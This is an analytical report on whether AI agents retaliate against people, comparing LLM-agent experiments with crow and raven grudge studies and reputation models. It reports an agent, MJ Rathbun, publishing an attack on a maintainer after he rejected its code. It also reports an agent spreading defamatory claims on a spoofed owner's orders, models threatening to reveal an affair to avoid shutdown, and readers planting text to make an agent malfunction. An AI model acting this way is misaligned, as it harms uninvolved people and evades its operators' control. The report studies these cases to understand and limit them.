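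### Experiments in which agents could strike back

One disputed incident can't show how often agents retaliate. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) put 15 models into simulated societies in which agents divided points among themselves and others, and then had an agent's own group betray it. Most agents withdrew. On 13 of the 15 models, they kept eight or nine of their ten points rather than giving them to a rival or neutral group. This resembles refusal and avoidance more than revenge, but it still harmed innocent agents, because on 12 models the betrayed agents also gave less to group members who had taken no part in the betrayal. Three uneventful rounds after the betrayal ended, the betrayed agents' stated attachment to their group had not recovered on any model. The agents had little opportunity for an outright attack, since the study measured their response by how they shared points.

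Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, gave agents that opportunity. Their agents, mostly run on GPT-5-mini, live in a simulated hunter-gatherer society where they can gather plants, hunt together, share food, rob each other and fight. Whoever strikes the last blow in a hunt gets all the food and decides whether to share it. The agents come in four moral types: selfish agents, those that care only about relatives, reciprocal agents that help those who help others, and universal agents that care about everyone.

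The agents retaliate, but their prompts practically instruct them to. After every step, an agent has to fill in a memory template that includes a section for a retaliation plan under each hunt. If the hunter who made the kill hasn't shared after three steps, then under the instructions the agent "shall start plan for retaliation". In the plan, the agent specifies whom to team up with, whether to rob or fight the offender, and how much damage to do, with a fight to the death as one option. The template has separate stages for warning the offender, carrying out the plan, and finishing or giving up. Before acting, the agent must also check whether it has followed through on retaliation "consistently and properly".

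Zhou and colleagues list altruistic punishment, which means paying a cost to punish a wrongdoer, among the effects that emerged from the agents' interactions rather than being built into the model. This is hard to accept, at least for the punishment of unfair hunters, because the agents' memory form has a field for revenge. If an agent plans revenge because the form includes that field, we can learn little from its plans about what it would do without the form.

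The simulation can still show whether a model can carry out a many-step plan for revenge, and how a society fares when some of its members retaliate. The universal agents were instructed never to rob or fight, even against someone who had hurt them. Across the four versions of the experiment, they survived to the end in 12 of 20 runs, compared with 10 for the reciprocal agents, 8 for those loyal to relatives and 4 for the selfish ones. Agents that couldn't retaliate therefore did about as well as the best of those that could. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the universal agents benefited from doing nothing that others could mistake for a threat. But they lived among agents that could punish robbers, so these results don't show that a society without any retaliation would do equally well.

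To study unprompted retaliation, researchers would have to delete the retaliation plan, the three-step rule and the follow-through check, while leaving robbery and fighting available. They could then compare how often agents attack hunters who shared and hunters who didn't. Zhou and colleagues tested agents without any memory, but that doesn't isolate the effect of the retaliation section. Developers of ordinary products face a similar problem, since a customer-service template with a field for "response to past bad behaviour" would encourage the model to invent a response.

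These targets were all other agents. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the target was a named person. Someone impersonated an agent's owner, described an invented emergency that included defamatory claims about this person, and told the agent to spread the word. The agent emailed everyone on its mailing list and others, and *Agents of Chaos* reports that it also tried to post the claims on Moltbook. This wasn't retaliation, because the person had done nothing to the agent and the agent believed it was following its owner's orders. But it shows how little persuasion an agent may need to damage someone's reputation.

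Shambaugh also cites tests at Anthropic in 2025, in which models threatened to reveal an extramarital affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived. Those threats were meant to prevent a future shutdown, so they too were coercion. No published test from 2026 appears to give an agent a record of how a real person once treated it, a way to refuse that person and a way to hurt them, and then measure which it chooses.

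### When punishment deters

People sometimes defend retaliation as a deterrent, and in the earlier games, a player who never responded to defection invited it. But punishment deters someone only if they are better off behaving well than badly, so the punisher has to be able to tell good behavior from bad.

Suppose an offence gains someone *g*, and retaliation costs them *h*. The agent retaliates against offenders with probability *p* and, by mistake, against innocent people with probability *e*. Offending is worth *g* − *ph* on average, and behaving well is worth −*eh*. Retaliation therefore deters when

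(*p* − *e*)*h* > *g*.

Here are three invented examples in which the offence gains 1:

| Offenders punished | Innocent people punished | Cost of punishment | Extra cost of offending | Does it deter? | Average loss to an innocent person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 3 | 1.5 | Yes | 0.3 |
| 60% | 40% | 3 | 0.6 | No | 1.2 |
| 60% | 40% | 6 | 1.2 | Yes | 2.4 |

An agent that confuses two people named David Chen, or records a fair complaint as hostility, has a high *e*. The agent in the second row harms people without deterring anyone. Doubling the punishment restores deterrence, but innocent people then lose more than an offender could have gained.

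The formula also assumes that people know about the punishment in advance. Shambaugh had no reason to expect an attack when he closed a routine request, so the threat of one couldn't have influenced him. A secret note that makes an agent's answers worse doesn't deter the person either, because they don't know they are being punished or what for.

Other maintainers who read about the attack, however, might accept a poor contribution from an agent to avoid becoming its next target. The attack would then have deterred them from rightly rejecting bad code. Shambaugh describes himself as a gatekeeper for the software supply chain because bad code in matplotlib would reach many other programs.

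### When punishment starts a feud

Retaliation ends a dispute only if the other side accepts it or gives up. Suppose that each act of retaliation provokes another with probability *r*, and that each is *m* times as harmful as the one before. If the first does harm *H*, the expected total is

*H* + *rmH* + (*rm*)²*H* + …,

which is *H*/(1 − *rm*) as long as *rm* is less than 1. If four in five acts provoke a response of equal size, the total harm is five times that of the first act. If the responses are also 30% larger each time, *rm* is 1.04 and the expected harm grows without limit.

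A response can easily be too large when the two sides disagree about what happened. Shambaugh saw closing the request as routine, so to him the attack on his character was unprovoked. In MJ Rathbun's account, closing it was discrimination and the attack was a response. Each side in such a dispute can believe it is only responding. A long memory can make this worse by keeping every past injury in view, as it did in the games where cooperation collapsed.

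This dispute didn't turn into a feud, largely because Shambaugh didn't escalate it. He told the operator he wasn't upset and they could contact him anonymously. He later found clues to their identity and location but chose not to publish them. However, Kim Bruning, a reader commenting on Shambaugh's blog, reported that many other people had planted text in the agent's repository to make it malfunction.

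Punishment may be less likely to start a feud when it comes from someone other than the victim. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, some betrayed agents saw the rest of their group publicly reprimand the offenders. On one model, gpt-5.6-terra, their favouritism towards the group recovered to 9.3, compared with 6.9 when the offenders returned the points, 6.1 when they apologised and 2.3 when nobody did anything. The victims didn't have to retaliate, and they learned that most of the group was on their side. These scores measure how far the victims were reconciled with the group, but not whether the reprimand made the offenders behave better.

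### Attacks that cost almost nothing

A person who wants to ruin someone's reputation has to research them, write the attack, and risk a lawsuit and damage to their own reputation. Most people who feel wronged don't go that far. The AI agent MJ Rathbun, which doesn't need to sleep or calm down, wrote its code, investigated Shambaugh and published the attack in about two hours.

Suppose someone would gain 1,000 units of value from forcing a maintainer to accept some code. If the time and risk of a personal attack amount to a loss of 100 units, the attack is worthwhile only when it has more than a 10% chance of working. If using an agent reduces that loss to 1 unit, a chance of more than 0.1% is enough, and the same person can try it on hundreds of maintainers. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things* similarly argues that some people refrain from blackmail only because it is difficult and they would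 probably get caught.

Defending oneself doesn't get easier in the same way. Shambaugh spent hours drafting a reply on the day of the attack. He already knew how OpenClaw agents worked and had removed much of his personal information from the web. He expects most future targets to be less prepared.

An agent's threats are also more believable than a person's because it loses almost nothing by carrying them out, while people often fail to carry out threats that would hurt them too. It is hard to deter the agent by threatening its reputation, because its owner can rename it or start another copy. The owner is therefore the obvious person to hold responsible, if somebody can find them.

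### Who is responsible

MJ Rathbun argued in a post that a human subordinate can be corrected or dismissed, whereas an operator can do little with an agent except add a line to its instructions. It added that its own operator did not tell it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. But operators can also rewrite an agent's personality file, remove its access to a blog or switch it off, all of which are easier than dismissing an employee. MJ Rathbun's operator could have done any of these things on the first day, but instead sent it one sentence about professionalism.

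*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that a California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomy as a complete defence against liability. The law doesn't settle how to divide the blame among these parties.

Yao proposes dividing responsibility according to where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. The nearest comparison is the rule that employers pay for harm their employees do on the job, but may not have to when an employee was acting for their own purposes. Yao calls the equivalent behaviour in agents "autonomous drift" and would treat it partly under the rules for defective products.

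The matplotlib case is hard to classify. The operator denies asking for an attack on Shambaugh and, if that is true, the attack looks like drift. But by their own account, they had told the agent to blog often, respond to comments and not ask first. Those instructions clearly covered publishing an unreviewed post about a GitHub dispute, so the operator can fairly claim surprise only at the post's content. If the product is to blame instead, it is unclear whose product it was, because the agent combined free software, models from several companies and a file it may have partly written itself.

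Yao's method also relies on a full log of what the user and the agent did, but only the GitHub activity is public. *No One to Blame* (2026) used 20 questions to look for features of OpenClaw that leave nobody accountable. It too was limited to public information, from three sources, and therefore recorded some problems as "not detected" instead of ruling them out.

Before a court can divide the blame, the victim has to find the operator. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward voluntarily and is still anonymous. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent that uses a model hosted by a company. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it. It could be an unusual reference number in a support message. The phrase passes into the agent's prompt, and the company searches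 a short period of its logs to find which account sent it.

Chocron and colleagues report that simple phrases worked almost perfectly against agents whose operators weren't trying to hide. If an operator tries to filter out such phrases, investigators can use features the agent needs for its task, such as a combination of subject and tone. The method can't trace an agent whose model runs entirely on its owner's computer. With MJ Rathbun, investigators might have had to ask several companies, since the operator kept switching models, but one match would have been enough to identify an account.

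## How crows and ravens learn and pass on which people are dangerous

Crows can give some idea of what happens to a bad reputation over ten or fifteen years. In 2006, researchers in Seattle taught the crows on a university campus to associate a particular mask with danger, then kept walking around in the mask for well over a decade to see how the birds reacted.

### The caveman mask

Shortly before Valentine's Day that year, a University of Washington team led by the biologist John Marzluff put on rubber caveman masks, caught seven crows on campus, fitted identifying bands to their legs and released them a few minutes later. Marzluff and Angell describe the first tests in *How Crows Recognize Individual Humans, Warn Others*. Marzluff crossed the campus in a mask of Dick Cheney, then the US vice-president, which nobody had worn while trapping. One of the nine crows he met flew off calling,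 and the rest took no notice. Two days later he wore the caveman mask, and three of the 31 crows he met scolded him. Scolding is a burst of harsh calls, often with tail-flicking and staring, that crows normally direct at predators such as hawks.

The first crow to scold Marzluff had no bands, so the team had never handled it. He guessed that it had watched them catch another bird.

People who expect a crow to scold them might walk differently, so the team had students repeat the test. Some volunteers didn't know which mask was the dangerous one, but the crows still scolded whoever wore the caveman mask, according to *Crows hold grudges against individual humans for up to 17 years* (Falls, 2024). High Country News' *The crow knows your nose* reports that the crows scolded the wearer even when the mask was upside down or partly covered by a hat.

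The crows' reaction to a mask depended on what people wearing it had done locally, not on how alarming it looked. The campus crows had ignored the caveman mask before the trapping, which partly rules out the possibility that they simply found a caveman more alarming than a vice-president. Better evidence came from four more sites, where the team used ordinary faces moulded from their friends and, as Science World's *Angry Birds* explains, swapped the masks' roles from site to site. In downtown Seattle, the trappers wore the face of a man called Scott, and crows there screamed and dived at anyone who wore it. In rural Maltby, the trappers wore the face of a woman called Vivian, and crows there scolded people wearing her face and more or less ignored those wearing Scott's.

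Marzluff, Walls and colleagues (2010) found in *Lasting recognition of threatening people by wild American crows* that crows still recognised the dangerous face (a mask) after at least 2.7 years. Hamilton (2012) notes in *Crows Can Distinguish Faces In a Crowd* that the response persisted although the crows saw the mask only about twice a year.

Changing the walker's mask is much like giving an AI agent one person's stored record in place of another's. The walker behaves the same way each time, and only the identity changes. By the definitions used for agents, these crows had a stance, and it was also a grudge because it lasted for years after the trapping.

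### How crows that were never trapped learned the face

In *Social learning spreads knowledge about dangerous humans among American crows*, Cornell, Marzluff and Pecoraro (2012) trapped 7 to 15 crows at each of five sites near Seattle to study how crows without bands learned which people were dangerous. They found evidence that these other crows learned in three ways.

Some crows that hadn't been caught scolded the trappers' mask as soon as the trapping was over, probably because they had watched other crows being caught. A captured crow attracts a noisy mob, and the birds in it see the trapper's face beside the struggling crow. Other uncaught crows seem to have learned later from adult neighbours, since crows that were on their own and had never been caught also came to scold the mask. Young crows learned from their parents, and scolded the mask independently after their parents had scolded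 it in front of them.

The lone birds and the independent young are the important cases, because a crow that scolds alone must have recognised something, while a crow in a mob may only be joining in without having learned anything about the face.

*The Role of Animal Cognition in Human-Wildlife Interactions*, a 2020 review, explains the process as observational conditioning. The sight and sound of other crows scolding is alarming in itself, and a crow that is looking at a person when this happens comes to associate that person with danger. It does so without learning what the person did. The target can also be harmless. *Social learning and culture in birds*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which captive blackbirds learned to mob an unfamiliar object after seeing or hearing another blackbird do so.

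Over five years at one site, scolding doubled in frequency and spread at least 1.2 km from where researchers had trapped crows. News reports give steeper increases. The Taipei Times (2011) reported that the share of campus crows that scolded rose from 20% to 60% in five years, while Castro (2011), in *Grudge-Holding Crows Pass on Their Anger to Family and Friends*, reported a rise from 26% in the first two weeks to about 66% within three years. Single walks varied far more, because one scolding crow attracts others. On Marzluff's first walk, 3 of 31 crows scolded, and on a later one, according to Falls, 47 of 53 did. The exact rate is uncertain, but the team had trapped only seven crows on campus, so at least 40 of those 47 had learned to scold without being trapped there.

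Crows that had been trapped told the dangerous mask from neutral ones more precisely than crows that had learned about it from other crows. Cornell and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between information that is accurate but hard to get and information that is easier to get but less reliable. A trapped crow sees the face from a few centimetres away, while a crow at the edge of a mob may learn little more than a heavy brow and some orange skin. As this knowledge spread across campus, the trapped crows became a small minority of those that reacted to the face. A person's bad reputation could therefore become less accurate on average even if no crow's memory got worse.

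### What a single alarm call can do

The Seattle team couldn't control what each wild crow saw or heard, so they had to infer how the untrapped crows had learned. *Social learning about dangerous people by wild jackdaws* (Lee, Régli and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on jackdaws, which are small relatives of crows. The researchers used a loudspeaker to control what the birds heard at 34 nest boxes in Cornwall, in south-west England.

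An experimenter in a latex mask visited each pair of birds on three consecutive days, sat 30 metres from the nest box and stared at it. On the second day, when the first parent landed on the box, the loudspeaker played five calls from a single jackdaw. Some pairs heard scolding, and the others heard contact calls, which jackdaws use in many situations and which don't signal danger. The mask used with scolding at one site was used with contact calls at another.

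On the third day, females that had heard scolding took, on average, 53% less time than on the first day to land on the nest box after coming back to the area, while those that had heard contact calls took 63% longer. A faster return can be a sign of fear, because a parent that thinks someone is threatening its chicks has good reason to hurry back to defend them and watch the intruder. An earlier experiment found that jackdaws responded the same way to a mask they had seen during an intrusion at their nest.

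The result is fairly fragile. Lee and colleagues analysed only females, because too few males had heard the playback, and the finding about landing is based on 21 birds. They also measured how long females waited on the box before going in and how long they stayed inside, and neither changed. If three independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. The test also came just one day after the calls, so it isn't evidence of lasting memory. The result still fits the Seattle findings, and it suggests that a bird can learn to be wary of a person without a mob, from a few seconds of calling by one bird it can't see.

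Lee and colleagues found no sign that jackdaws take more notice of neighbours than of strangers, as they had expected. Calls from a colony more than 5 km away had about the same effect as calls from nearby birds, but with so few females, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

### Ravens that remembered for four years

Because wild birds are hard to follow individually, Blum, Fitch and Bugnyar (2020), in *Rapid Learning and Long-Term Memory for Dangerous Humans in Ravens (Corvus corax)*, used 16 captive ravens in Austria that all had the same view of events. Someone in a black-haired mask stood in front of the aviaries holding a dead raven, shook it, spread its wings, dropped it and picked it up again. On the same days, the same person came past empty-handed in a red-haired mask. The ravens saw the dead bird only four times. Over the next four years, the team showed them both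 masks 28 times without it.

The ravens kept scolding the black-haired mask more than the red-haired one, and the difference didn't shrink significantly with time. But there is little data for the last years, with three test days in 2014 and one in 2015, by which time most of the birds had left the research station.

Unlike the Seattle research, the study did not swap which mask was dangerous. The black-haired mask was the dangerous one for every bird, because the aviaries were so close together that all the ravens could see every presentation. A dislike of black hair is unlikely to explain the result, since the ravens had hardly scolded either mask before the training. A reaction to carrying is harder to rule out. The person in the neutral mask never carried anything, so the ravens may have learned to distrust someone who carries any object, not only a dead raven.

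The ravens differed greatly in how much they scolded, and rank explained much of the difference. Blum and colleagues rated each bird's dominance from the fights and threats it won and lost, using the Elo system from chess, and found that higher-ranked ravens scolded for longer. When Anton, the dominant male in one group, left the station, a raven called Jonas became dominant and began to scold more, presumably because of his new rank rather than a better memory of the mask.

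Scolding is a poor measure of what a bird knows. One raven, Ray, never scolded in four years of testing. He may not have learned the face, or he may have recognized it and kept quiet. Blum and colleagues saw high-ranking ravens attack low-ranking ones that scolded intensely, though they didn't study this systematically. They suggest testing birds alone to find out which silent ones can tell the masks apart.

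The paper is less reliable when it describes other people's work. In the jackdaw experiments, the birds returned to their nests sooner, but the paper says they took longer.

### Learning who cheats

The people in these studies appeared to threaten the birds' lives. In *Ravens remember the nature of a single reciprocal interaction sequence* (2017), Müller, Massen and colleagues tested a milder offence at the same Austrian station. They taught nine hand-raised ravens to swap bread for cheese, which ravens much prefer. Each bird then met two women it didn't know, one who always handed over the cheese and one who took the bread and ate the cheese herself. A second raven watched from the next compartment.

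Two days later, and again after about a month, each bird could take its bread to either woman or to a third whom it had never met. The third woman simply gave the bread back, so the bird could choose again. These are the birds' first choices between the fair and the unfair woman:

| | Two days later | About a month later |
|---|---|---|
| **Ravens that had traded** | 7 fair, 0 unfair | 8 fair, 1 unfair |
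| **Ravens that had watched** | 4 fair, 4 unfair | 5 fair, 2 unfair |

The ravens that had traded clearly remembered who had cheated them. If they had been choosing at random, at least eight of the nine would have picked the fair woman only 2% of the time. The result after a month isn't a pure test of a month's memory, because most of the birds had dealt with both women again in the test after two days. The birds avoided the woman who had cheated by taking their bread elsewhere, but the study gave them no way to punish her.

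The ravens that had only watched showed no preference after two days. After a month they favoured the fair woman five to two, but random choice would produce a split at least that favourable to her 23% of the time. By then the watchers had also had a chance to interact with the women directly.

The experiment was too small to rule out that ravens can learn about cheats by watching. With eight birds, at least seven had to choose the fair woman for the result to be significant. If watching made each raven choose her three times out of four, that would happen only 37% of the time. Müller and colleagues also point out that the watchers may have had a good reason to ignore what they saw. In the station's daily routine, people often rewarded one raven and not another, depending on whose turn it was, so a woman who refused to trade with one bird might well trade with the next.

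Experiments have found birds learning from others which people are dangerous, but this one didn't find them learning from others which people are unfair. The results aren't directly comparable, because the crows and jackdaws heard alarm calls, while the watching ravens heard nothing designed to warn them. The cheated ravens did become noisy and restless, which Müller and colleagues interpreted as frustration. There may also be a real difference in what birds learn from each other, because a crow that ignores a warning about a trapper could die, while a raven that ignores a warning about a cheat loses only a piece of bread.

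### What mobbing is for, and what it costs

Mobbing means that several animals gather to harass a threat, sometimes only with calls and sometimes with physical attacks. Its most obvious purpose is to make a predator leave. The masked walkers in these experiments always left anyway, but Blum and colleagues suggest that their leaving could have rewarded the birds for scolding and encouraged more of it. Scolding did increase over the years, both in their ravens and among the Seattle crows.

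Mobs also teach other crows which people are dangerous. Marzluff told BirdNote, a radio programme, that this may be their most important function. The Seattle findings partly support him, because many of the scolding crows had never been trapped.

A third purpose is showing off. Approaching a predator is dangerous, so a bird that does it advertises its strength. This would explain why the dominant ravens scolded most and they scolded more in groups with a higher proportion of males. Paired ravens in the aviaries also scolded more, although they had no young to teach. Blum and colleagues cite work on 19 bird species in which males mobbed more intensely when females were present.

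Despite these benefits, mobbing takes time and energy and brings birds close to something that might kill them. Lee and colleagues mention mobs of up to 40 crows that called for as long as ten minutes, during which they were not feeding or guarding their nests. The Austrian ravens each scolded less in larger groups, perhaps because they could leave the scolding to others.

However, a single bird facing a person on a path loses very little by calling a few times. Suppose that being caught is 100 times as bad for a crow as scolding, and that scolding prevents capture. The crow should then scold anyone whose chance of being dangerous is above 1%, and at that threshold it will scold 99 harmless people for every trapper. Marzluff and Angell similarly write that it seems safer to cry wolf occasionally. The calculation leaves out the inconvenience to the 99 people because it doesn't affect the crow.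 An AI agent that counted only its owner's losses would suspect harmless people just as readily.

### Scolding the wrong person

A few crows on the Seattle campus did scold the Cheney mask. They may have confused the two faces or scolded it as a precaution. Another of Marzluff's tests favours the second explanation, at least for some birds. Two people, one in the dangerous mask and one in a neutral mask, walked towards a crow together, then separated, rejoined and separated again. The crow always followed the person in the dangerous mask. Crows could evidently tell the faces apart when they saw both, so some of those that scolded the Cheney mask on its own may have been unsure. The Austrian ravens also began to scold their neutral mask more towards the end of the study, though still less than the dangerous one.

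Crows can also come to treat a person as dangerous even if that person has never harmed a bird. In *Wild American crows use funerals to learn about danger*, Swift (2015) presented wild crows with unfamiliar people alongside a dead crow, and found that the birds used such scenes to identify new predators. Crows responded with alarm calls and avoided the area for at least seven weeks, according to *When to mob?*, a 2025 study of raven families. A person carrying a dead crow may have killed it, but may equally have found it on the road and be taking it away to dispose of it.

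It is much harder to establish why crows attack someone outside experiments. The New York Times' *If you think you can hold a grudge, consider the crow* (2024) describes how crows dive-bombed Lisa Joyce in Vancouver one July evening, landing on her head eight times by her count. She later found that they had also attacked several other women in her neighbourhood, all with long blond hair, and wondered whether the birds held a grudge against someone who looked like them. Lynne Peeples, a blond science writer in Seattle, suspected a particular man. After a crow pecked her head while she was jogging around a lake, she saw a man with a long blond ponytail kicking at ducks by the water.

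Mistaken identity is plausible in both cases, given what happened to the Cheney mask, but neither case comes close to proving it. Most crow attacks happen in spring and early summer, when parents defend their nests against anyone who comes near, and they don't need to remember a face to do that. CrowTrax, a map started by a Vancouver resident, has collected more than 8,000 reports of attacks in eight years. Nobody can tell from these reports whether crows single out blond women without also counting the blond women who walk past the same trees without being attacked.

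Gene Carter, a computer specialist in Seattle and one of the newspaper's cases, knew what had provoked the crows. He had thrown a rake into the air when they were closing in on a robin's nest in his garden. For most of a year, crows watched him through his windows, waited at his bus stop and dived at him on the walk home. This ended when he moved house. Crows can also take a liking to people. Jill Bennett, a Vancouver radio host, began to carry peanuts and kibble after crows attacked her, and a pair started following her on her walks. When a third crow dived at her, the pair chased it away. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with the experiments, in which crows treated one person differently wherever that person went.

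### Seventeen years

Marzluff now estimates that a crow's grudge lasts around 17 years, and many headlines have repeated the figure. It comes from campus data that he had not published when The New York Times reported it. About seven years into the experiment, around half the crows he met scolded the caveman mask. Scolding declined over the next decade, until one September he met 16 crows on a walk and, for the first time, every one ignored him.

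Sixteen crows is a small sample. If 10% of the campus crows would still have scolded, a walk past 16 of them would be silent about 18% of the time, and more often if scolding birds tend to be found together. Science World reports that an occasional bird was still scolding in 2024. Falls dates the silent walk to September 2023, while the newspaper's account points to September 2024.

Also, no single crow is likely to have held the grudge for 17 years. The oldest known wild crow reached 16, according to UW Bothell (2026), and any bird the team trapped in February 2006 would have been older than that by autumn 2023. In the later years, nearly all the scolding must have come from crows that had learned the face from others. The grudge lasted as a tradition among the campus crows, and how long it lasted depended on how well each generation taught the next.

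A rough calculation shows how much teaching matters. Suppose a fifth of the crows die each year, an invented rate, and young ones replace them. If none of the young learn the face, the share of crows that know it falls by 20% a year, from half at the peak to about 5% ten years later. If crows that know the face teach it to half of their young, the share falls by only 10% a year and is still about 17% by then. Under these assumptions, the near-silence on campus would mean that crows had mostly stopped passing on the warning.

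The crows may have stopped because the caveman only walked around after 2006, so any crow that ignored him would have learned that nothing happened. If Falls is right that masked walkers also fed the crows, they had even more reason to stop. But each walk also gave older crows an occasion to scold the mask in front of young ones. The researchers were therefore refreshing the memory each time they measured it, much as a memory system that ranks notes by recency refreshes an old note about an insult each time it retrieves it. Without the walks, the crows might have forgotten the face sooner, or the trapped crows might have feared it until they died because they had no chance to learn that it was harmless.

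### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

A frightening event and a memory for faces are enough to give these birds a lasting negative stance towards one individual, without language or a human sort of resentment. University of Washington's *Crows react to threats in human like way* (2012) describes brain scans of 12 crows, which link the sight of a threatening face to the amygdala, a region that also stores negative associations in mammals. A language model has a line of text instead of an amygdala, so it resembles the birds only in behaviour.

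The comparison supports caution about second-hand judgements. Crows that had learned from others were quicker to treat the wrong face as dangerous, and they never learned what the caveman had done. The next reader of a note that contains only the word "hostile" is in much the same position.

These experiments give much less support to the idea that agents will take revenge. A crow that dives at a trapper may be defending itself against a present threat, as crows do when they mob hawks, rather than retaliating, since a person who caught crows last year might do it again. Even the crows that pursued Carter from his bus stop could have been driving off a man they knew to throw things. To show revenge, researchers would need crows to keep attacking someone who plainly could no longer hurt them, to their own detriment and with no young birds or rivals watching. None of these experiments tested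 that. Similarly, an agent that turns down a customer who once cheated it may be punishing the customer or just taking a precaution.

Birds also can't copy a memory. Marzluff and Angell recorded crows scolding people, hawks and raccoons, and found no special call for dangerous people, so a crow apparently can't warn others about someone who isn't there. Warnings therefore spread slowly, and the scolding took up to five years to spread 1.2 km. The slow spread limits the damage a wrong warning can do, and any crow could discover for itself that the person in the caveman mask had become harmless. Agents can copy files to each other without that delay, and the files don't grow old and die, as the seven trapped crows presumably did while the scolding faded.

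Finally, mobbing is loud and takes the birds effort each time. Its target notices immediately, unlike the customer who got a curt reply in June. Because they knew they were being mobbed, Carter could connect the attacks with the rake and Bennett could try peanuts.

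## Models of reputation: how third parties treat someone with a bad name

After researchers trapped crows while wearing a caveman mask, most of the crows that scolded the mask had never seen the trapping. People also turn against someone on the word of others. This can be useful, because it gives everyone a reason to behave well even towards people they will never meet again. Theorists call this indirect reciprocity and study it with simple mathematical models. In most of these models, the only consequence of a bad name is that others stop helping, so they are more informative about AI agents that refuse to help people than about agents that attack them.

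### When a good name is worth its cost

One model uses the donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 in a large population. Nobody meets the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity is impossible. In each meeting, a donor decides whether to help a recipient, and everyone plays both roles equally often. Donors know the recipient's reputation with probability *q* and refuse to help only those they know to have a bad name.

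If everyone follows this rule, each person pays *c* as a donor and receives *b* as a recipient, which makes *b* − *c* over the two turns. Someone who never helps pays nothing but soon has a bad name, and then gets help only from donors who don't know about it. That is worth (1 − *q*)*b*. Following the rule is better when

*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which means *q* > *c*/*b*.

With these numbers, conditional helping is worthwhile only if donors know more than a third of reputations. A conditional helper earns 2, while a defector earns 1.5 if donors know half of reputations and 2.4 if they know only a fifth. The condition has the same form as the one for two players who meet repeatedly, with the chance of being recognised in place of the chance of another round.

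This shows that conditional helpers can hold off a few defectors, but it doesn't show that they can get started among many. Suppose that a share *x* of the population are conditional helpers, the rest always defect, and refusing a defector does no harm to one's own name. A conditional helper receives *bx*. The helper pays *c* on meeting either another helper or an unrecognised defector, which has probability *x* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *q*). A defector receives *bx*(1 − *q*). The helper earns more when

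*x* > *c*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(*b* − *c*)).

If donors know half of all reputations, helping is advantageous only when conditional helpers make up more than half of the population. If donors know 90% of reputations, about 6% is enough.

The assumption that refusing a defector doesn't harm the refuser's reputation is important. Someone who sees only that Dan turned Carol away can't tell whether Dan is selfish or Carol has a bad name.

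### Four ways to judge a donor

An assessment norm settles such cases. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, compare the four norms that theorists discuss most. Under each norm, an observer gives the donor one of these ratings:

| Norm | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
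|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | good | bad | good | bad |
| **Simple standing** | good | bad | good | good |
| **Shunning** | good | bad | bad | bad |
| **Stern judging** | good | bad | bad | good |

All four rules judge dealings with good recipients the same way and differ only over dealings with bad ones. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation. When the recipient is bad, simple standing gives the donor a good name for either helping or refusing, while shunning gives the donor a bad name for both. Stern judging is the only one of the four that approves of helping the good and refusing the bad while condemning the other two actions, so under it a donor always has exactly one way to earn a good name.

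Image scoring penalizes people for following it, even though it seems fair. *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (Uchida and Sasaki, 2013) describes how bad names then spread. Dan refuses to help Carol because she has a bad name, and he gets a bad name for it. Erin refuses to help Dan and gets one too, although everyone who condemns her would have done the same.

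A short calculation gives the size of the problem. Suppose that everyone is a conditional helper, everyone knows and agrees on all reputations, one intended act of help in 100 fails, and one rating in 100 comes out wrong. A donor who meets a good recipient ends up with a good name 98% of the time under any of the four norms. Call the chance of a good name after meeting a bad recipient *k*. The share *h* of people in good standing then settles where

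*h* = 0.98*h* + *k*(1 − *h*), which means *h* = *k*/(0.02 + *k*).

Under simple standing and stern judging, donors who refuse a bad recipient keep their good name unless someone makes a mistake, so *k* is 0.99 and 98% of people are in good standing. Under image scoring and shunning, donors who refuse a bad recipient get a good name only by mistake, so *k* is 0.01 and only about a third of people are in good standing. Making both kinds of error ten times rarer barely changes that share, because good names then also recover ten times more slowly.

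### The leading eight

An observer can also consider the donor's own standing before the meeting. The donor may be good or bad, the recipient may be good or bad, and the donor may help or refuse, which makes eight cases to judge. Rating each case good or bad gives 2⁸ = 256 possible ways of judging. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all of them in the 2000s, together with the possible rules for whom to help. They found eight combinations, now called the leading eight, that keep nearly everyone cooperating and in which nobody gains by behaving differently.

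The eight successful norms, known as the leading eight, all give the same verdict in five of eight cases, according to the table in Murase and Hilbe (2023), *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*. Helping a good person earns a good name, and refusing a good person earns a bad one, whatever the donor's previous standing. A good donor who refuses a bad person stays good. The verdict can go either way in the other three cases, which are a good donor who helps a bad person, a bad donor who helps a bad person, and a bad donor who refuses one. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. Simple standing and stern judging belong to the leading eight. Image scoring and shunning don't, because they condemn a good donor for refusing a bad person.

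Under the social norms known as the leading eight, someone with a bad name can always regain a good one by helping one good person. Murase and Hilbe call this "apology and forgiveness", one of four principles they identify behind these norms. When an AI agent stores a note calling someone "hostile", no such rule applies unless a developer writes one.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) works out exactly which norms are stable when everyone shares the same ratings, and again finds the leading eight. But shared ratings are a demanding condition, which fits a website that shows everyone the same score for each seller better than it fits thousands of agents that each keep their own notes.

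### How one mistake spreads

Suppose everyone uses stern judging but keeps a private list of who is good. Ivy and Jack agree about everyone except Carol. Ivy correctly considers her good, but Jack misread something she did and considers her bad.

Dan helps Carol, whom Ivy rates good and Jack mistakenly rates bad. Ivy therefore rates Dan good for helping her, while Jack rates him bad. If Dan had refused, the ratings would have been reversed, so Ivy and Jack disagree about Dan whatever he does. When Erin then helps Dan, they disagree about Erin as well. Later Jack meets Dan and refuses to help him, as the norm requires. Ivy sees Jack refuse a good person and lowers her rating of him, although Jack has followed the norm throughout and his only mistake was about Carol.

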